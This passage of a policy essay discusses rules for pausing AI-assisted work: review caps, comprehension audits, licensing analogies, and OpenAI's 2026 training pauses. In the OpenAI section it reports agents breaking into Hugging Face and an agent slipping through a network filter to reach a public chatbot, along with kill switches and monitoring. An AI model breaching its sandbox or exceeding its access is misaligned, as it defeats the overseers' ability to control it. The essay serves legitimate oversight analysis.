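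However, reviewers could make room in the queue by approving changes without reading them, so managers also need to limit daily merges per reviewer. If a proper review takes half an hour and each reviewer has three hours a day for it, the limit would be six. A reviewer who rushed through six in ten minutes would not get any more code merged that day.

If only the number of pull requests is limited, agents can still fit more code into each one, so the limits should also cover length. A limit on agent runs is easier to enforce, but one run might change a single line or thousands.

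A company could choose the numbers by adapting Naito's method for setting the cap on hours. It would compare reviewers' daily workloads with the faults they miss, keep the workload below the point where misses start to rise, and occasionally plant known faults to see whether that point has moved.

These limits are still mostly a proposal, and Ronacher reports no measurements from teams that use them. curl's pause is the closest thing to a trial, but the project could not control what strangers sent afterwards. A company that limited its own agents would not have that problem, though it would have to accept slower output.

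### Objections

*Limits exclude newcomers and poorer applicants.* Naito replies that overloaded institutions already treat them badly, because hurried reviewers fall back on affiliation or reputation. This is a good defence of a cap that gives everyone the same allowance, but it doesn't justify endorsements or lists of trusted contributors, which openly rely on reputation. Under those systems, a capable newcomer with no contacts may never get the chance to earn trust.

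Waiting is fairer than a fee in one respect, since everyone has the same number of hours. But it is a greater burden for a low-paid worker who must take a day off than for a company that can hire someone to wait. Regional offices, limits on waiting time and hardship waivers would reduce that burden, though Naito accepts that they would not remove it.

*Limits delay real warnings.* Naito would exempt urgent types of case, such as requests for emergency court orders. That works when the type of case shows that it is urgent, but not for security reports, because anyone can call a report critical. Stenberg says that when curl paid more for critical flaws, every reporter claimed to have found one. If the outsider who found curl's serious flaw in September had found it in early July, the report could have waited a month. Nobody has a good answer to this, since reviewers have to read the reports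 to find the urgent ones.

*Limits reward large submissions.* This has happened with patent fees. After the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Specifications grew longer for two decades under a fee schedule that charged for extra claims but hardly for length. Counting several features at once makes such workarounds harder, but only until applicants learn to keep all the counts low.

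*Limits disadvantage whoever adopts them alone.* Applicants can submit elsewhere, and losing submissions may suit a free server run by volunteers but not a journal that charges authors for each paper. Cutts notes that several journals and conferences now have similar caps, so applicants have fewer alternatives. Naito's design does not cover coordination between institutions. The objection is harder to answer for competing companies, because a company that slows its agents to the speed of its reviewers may lose customers to a rival that does not. Unless customers or a regulator demand the same limit from everyone, the company has to hope that customers will find better-reviewed software worth the wait.

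## Can work be stopped when people no longer understand it?

A team can stay within every limit on volume and still approve changes that none of its members could explain. A second kind of stopping rule therefore halts work on a system when the people responsible for it can no longer explain or control it, and lets work resume only when they can.

A usable rule of this kind has five parts:

1. A *measure*, such as how well people explain a change without AI help, how many planted faults they catch, or how long they take to diagnose a failure.
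2. A *threshold*, fixed before anyone knows the result.
3. Someone with the *authority* to stop the work, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on finishing it.
4. A *consequence*, which says exactly what stops.
5. A *condition for restarting*.

At the accounting company, an outside programmer could pick three recent changes to the tax module each month and ask the engineers to explain them without help. If the engineers could not explain two of them, AI agents would stop changing the module until the engineers could explain three new ones. Without a set threshold and a condition for restarting, managers could decide that a bad result was not bad enough to pause the work, or end the pause because somebody had lost patience.

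Most existing ideas include only some of these parts. Lin and colleagues' Cognitive Integrity Threshold is a minimum level of understanding, but nobody has measured it. Chan and colleagues propose metrics without setting thresholds for them.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues published a design in October 2026 that has all five parts. It works like the oral defence of a thesis:

1. *Selection.* Auditors, ideally outsiders who spend months inside the laboratory, choose a "contribution", which is a piece of work that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs. It could be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to training, and might involve hundreds of agent runs. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of careless review.
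2. *Preparation.* The auditors study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible.
3. *Examination.* The people responsible get short notice and answer questions for up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them.
4. *Grading.* The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. Each important aspect needs at least one person who can explain it, but nobody has to explain everything. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.
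5. *Appeal.* The team can ask for corrections and appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't buy time to study. Any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.
6. *Pause and rollback.* The laboratory may not release or internally use any system that depends on the failed contribution until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

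The audit requires a deep understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. It doesn't require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that and every team would fail such a requirement.

Two invented cases, which Claude wrote and the researchers edited, show the difference between passing and failing. In the first, a team has built a system that tests versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the team leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one ever has. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every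 pull request.

In the second case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, runs the test again and reports the second result. The reasoning is weak, but the engineer can say what happened, what might have caused it and what remains unknown, so the team passes with advice to be more rigorous. A pass means only that people understand their work, so a laboratory would still need ordinary review to catch mistakes.

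### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n, if one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, it takes 17 audits to have at least a 99% chance of finding a failure, though 16 come very close. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90.

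| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A single failure is weak evidence that failures are common. Even if only 5% of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. One failure is reason enough to pause the work that failed, but a rule that stops a whole department needs a higher threshold. If the failure rate were 25%, 17 audits would find three or more failures 84% of the time, compared with only 5% of the time if the rate were 5%. Passing all 17 audits is also weak evidence that failures are rare, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 16%.

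Auditors can find problems sooner by looking where they expect them. If they can identify a group of contributions in which a quarter would fail, 17 audits of that group are enough, even if the failure rate across the laboratory is 5%. They would still need random audits to track the overall trend.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time staff spend training the auditors and giving them access. At that rate, 90 audits in three months would need about eight full-time auditors. A company that spends billions on computing could easily pay them, but it would be harder to find eight people who are expert enough and don't already work for an AI laboratory. Everyone else would spend even more time than the auditors, because they would have to understand their own work well enough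 to pass.

### Passing without understanding

Staff might cram before an audit. Short notice limits this, and follow-up questions help expose memorised answers. The audit is meant to test what people understood when they approved the work, so they must say if they learned something afterwards. To check this, auditors rely partly on people's honesty and partly on records from the time, which an AI system may have written.

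The audits would still work if some teams crammed for them. If 25% of teams should fail but half of those passed by cramming, 17 audits would still find at least one failure about 90% of the time. The audits would stop working only if nearly all the teams that should fail learned to pass, which could happen if the questions became predictable.

Auditors could also come to depend on AI. They may use it to prepare, and would hardly have a choice if a contribution was made up of hundreds of agent runs. If the auditors and the team both learned about the work from the same model's summary, they could agree on the same mistake. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing the team's answers against the system. For example, they might ask what the system would do in an unusual case, then run that case.

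Independence is also a problem. There are few leading laboratories, so an auditing firm that annoys one loses much of its market. Outsiders would award the grade, but the laboratory's own research leaders, who have the most to lose from a late release, would enforce the pause. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer legally required audits by auditors the laboratory cannot choose.

Nobody has yet tried the method at a frontier laboratory. The proposed trial would not require the laboratory to stop any work. If the trial found no gaps in understanding, either the staff would understand their work well or the audit would be too weak to detect the gaps. The laboratory could tell which by including some people who had read only an AI summary of the contribution. If the auditors passed them too, the audit would need to be harder.

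### Reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already let people work only if they have demonstrated their ability. In the United States, people who operate a nuclear reactor's controls must pass a written examination and a practical test to get a licence, and they must requalify regularly. They must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under the direction of an active licence holder before resuming the job.

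This rule is easy to enforce because anyone can count shifts, but it would be harder to copy at an AI laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues point out that operators' examinations cover engineered systems whose principles people understand well. A reactor also changes slowly, whereas Bun's developers replaced their whole program in 11 days. A general licence could soon be out of date, which is a good reason to examine people on particular recent work instead.

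Pilots at US airlines must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The rules for the rest of the flight are looser. Since 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, but it has not set a minimum number of hours.

Some evidence suggests that practice maintains the skill. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann reported how precisely 126 airline pilots flew a manual landing approach in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land much more often, did better than long-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The researchers did not assign anyone to practise, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

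However, the ability to diagnose faults may be more at risk than manual control. The research that Margondai and colleagues cite found that pilots' ability to work out what had failed declined more than their manual control, which a count of landings would not reveal. Similarly, a programmer who wrote code by hand for an hour a week could satisfy a practice rule and still be unable to diagnose a fault in code written by agents. Practice for people who oversee AI should therefore include finding faults.

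### What has made OpenAI stop

OpenAI has stopped work several times in 2026, each time because of what its models did or could do. Its earlier pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. This stage of training rewards models for successful behaviour. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

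OpenAI announced the next pause on 25 September. Five days earlier, an agent in a restricted training environment had found a gap in the network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). Automated monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

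OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This condition for restarting is vague, because OpenAI judged its own confidence. During the pause, the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

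OpenAI has since made its work easier to stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the company's kill switch had failed in September. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), said that by November OpenAI could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that monitoring would stop the work automatically if a model reached the internet. Any stopping rule needs such a switch, but someone still has to decide when to use it.

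| | Comprehension audit | US reactor operators | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Unaided answers about a contribution | Examinations and shifts worked | A model's behaviour |
| Threshold | One critical gap | A pass, and seven eight-hour shifts a quarter | None published in advance |
| Who decides | Auditors | The regulator, under fixed rules | OpenAI |
| What stops | Releases that depend on the work | The operator's work at the controls | Training and evaluation of the top models |
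| Restart | Auditors verify the remedy | Retraining or 40 supervised hours | OpenAI is confident in its safeguards |

OpenAI does have fixed thresholds, but they concern what models can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a critical level of capability needs strong safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The framework says that OpenAI will "halt further development" at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed this threshold. Because the commitment is OpenAI's own, no outsider could settle whether it had.

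### Near exceptions

Bodkin and colleagues found no published rule at any frontier laboratory that lets work continue only if there is evidence that the people responsible for it understand it, though two of OpenAI's measures come close.

One rule, announced in August, covers serious alarms. When monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Not knowing what is happening is therefore a reason to stop. But the rule applies only after an alarm, and AI does most of the monitoring in that system.

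The other is OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, call for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. At each successive level, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

This would be a rule about human control, but the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. A laboratory with excellent AI monitors might also pass even if its staff understood very little. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair only if no specific threshold follows.

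Outside assessors could run the missing test of what staff understand, since they are already inside the laboratories. Anthropic has given six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, who will examine models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements also include discussions with employees. Neither company has asked its assessors to test staff understanding, but much of the access such an audit needs is in place.

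The law doesn't require such a test either. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can properly understand what the systems can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, and stop them. It doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including this one, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 is also aimed at systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than at the laboratory research that produces the next model.

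### Who stops first?

A laboratory that stops alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. OpenAI says its own pauses set it back against competitors. A week's pause matters much more to a company whose rivals are two weeks behind than to one whose rivals are a year behind. Staff are also most likely to approve work they have not understood when the race is close.

OpenAI's rules reflect this pressure. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to say publicly what it is doing. Still, the provision gives competitors some control over OpenAI's requirements.

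Comprehension audits disrupt less work than a general pause because a failed audit stops only the work that depends on one contribution. If 5% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would cause fewer than one stoppage on average. If loss of understanding were widespread, the audits would stop far more work. The rule is meant to do this, but a laboratory would also be most tempted to drop it then.

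Laboratories could adopt the same thresholds. Altman has discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement may be hard to reach. Shared rules are easiest to keep when everyone can check the same number. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. People's understanding is harder to compare, since someone who passes with a lenient examiner at one laboratory might fail at another. Having the same auditors examine several laboratories would help.

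Outside verification also lets each laboratory check whether its rivals are keeping their promises. It works only if verifiers can report a failure without losing access, and it does not cover laboratories that never signed up.

Legal duties would cover the laboratories that refuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining collective action by laboratories with government measures that change their incentives. But a law binds only the companies under its jurisdiction, and governments also compete with each other. According to Condon, President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Shortly before, he had agreed with President Xi to share information about the dangers of AI, a much weaker commitment than agreeing on when to stop.

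The three answers work best together, because a shared threshold needs someone to verify it and a penalty for ignoring it. Verification is probably the place to start, because the assessors are already at work and a laboratory could let them run a trial audit without slowing down.

Public services such as the police can stop using AI with less fear of falling behind, because they don't compete for customers. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, recommend that British police pause the operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. An independent national body would produce the evidence and decide when use could resume. Relins and Birks doubt that a human reviewer is a sufficient safeguard, since these models are good at producing persuasive explanations. Under their rule, work stops unless someone can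 show that it should continue, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

### What would people give up?

Requiring people to understand AI's work could mean doing without much of it. Suppose agents could make 100 useful contributions a month, but a team had time to understand only 20. If the other 80 included better cancer tests or repairs to vulnerable software, the delay would harm people. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still cannot fully explain how they work, and patients would not have been better off waiting for an explanation.

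Anaesthetics, however, could be tested without being understood, because anyone could see whether the patient felt pain and woke up. AI-written work can sometimes be tested this way too. When a proof checker accepts a theorem, for example, requiring people to understand the proof would gain little. The case for requiring understanding is much stronger where results are open to interpretation, where mistakes are irreversible, or where the work will train or grade the systems that do the next round of checking.

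Bodkin and colleagues are stricter about AI research. They want people to understand all of it until someone produces a strong *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe without human oversight. That could take a long time. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

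The sacrifice also depends on how long people take to learn what the agents have done. If clearer designs and explanations that people can test themselves halved this time, the same team could understand 40 contributions instead of 20. At present a laboratory gains little by making agents' work easier to follow, but under a comprehension rule, doing so would let it release more.
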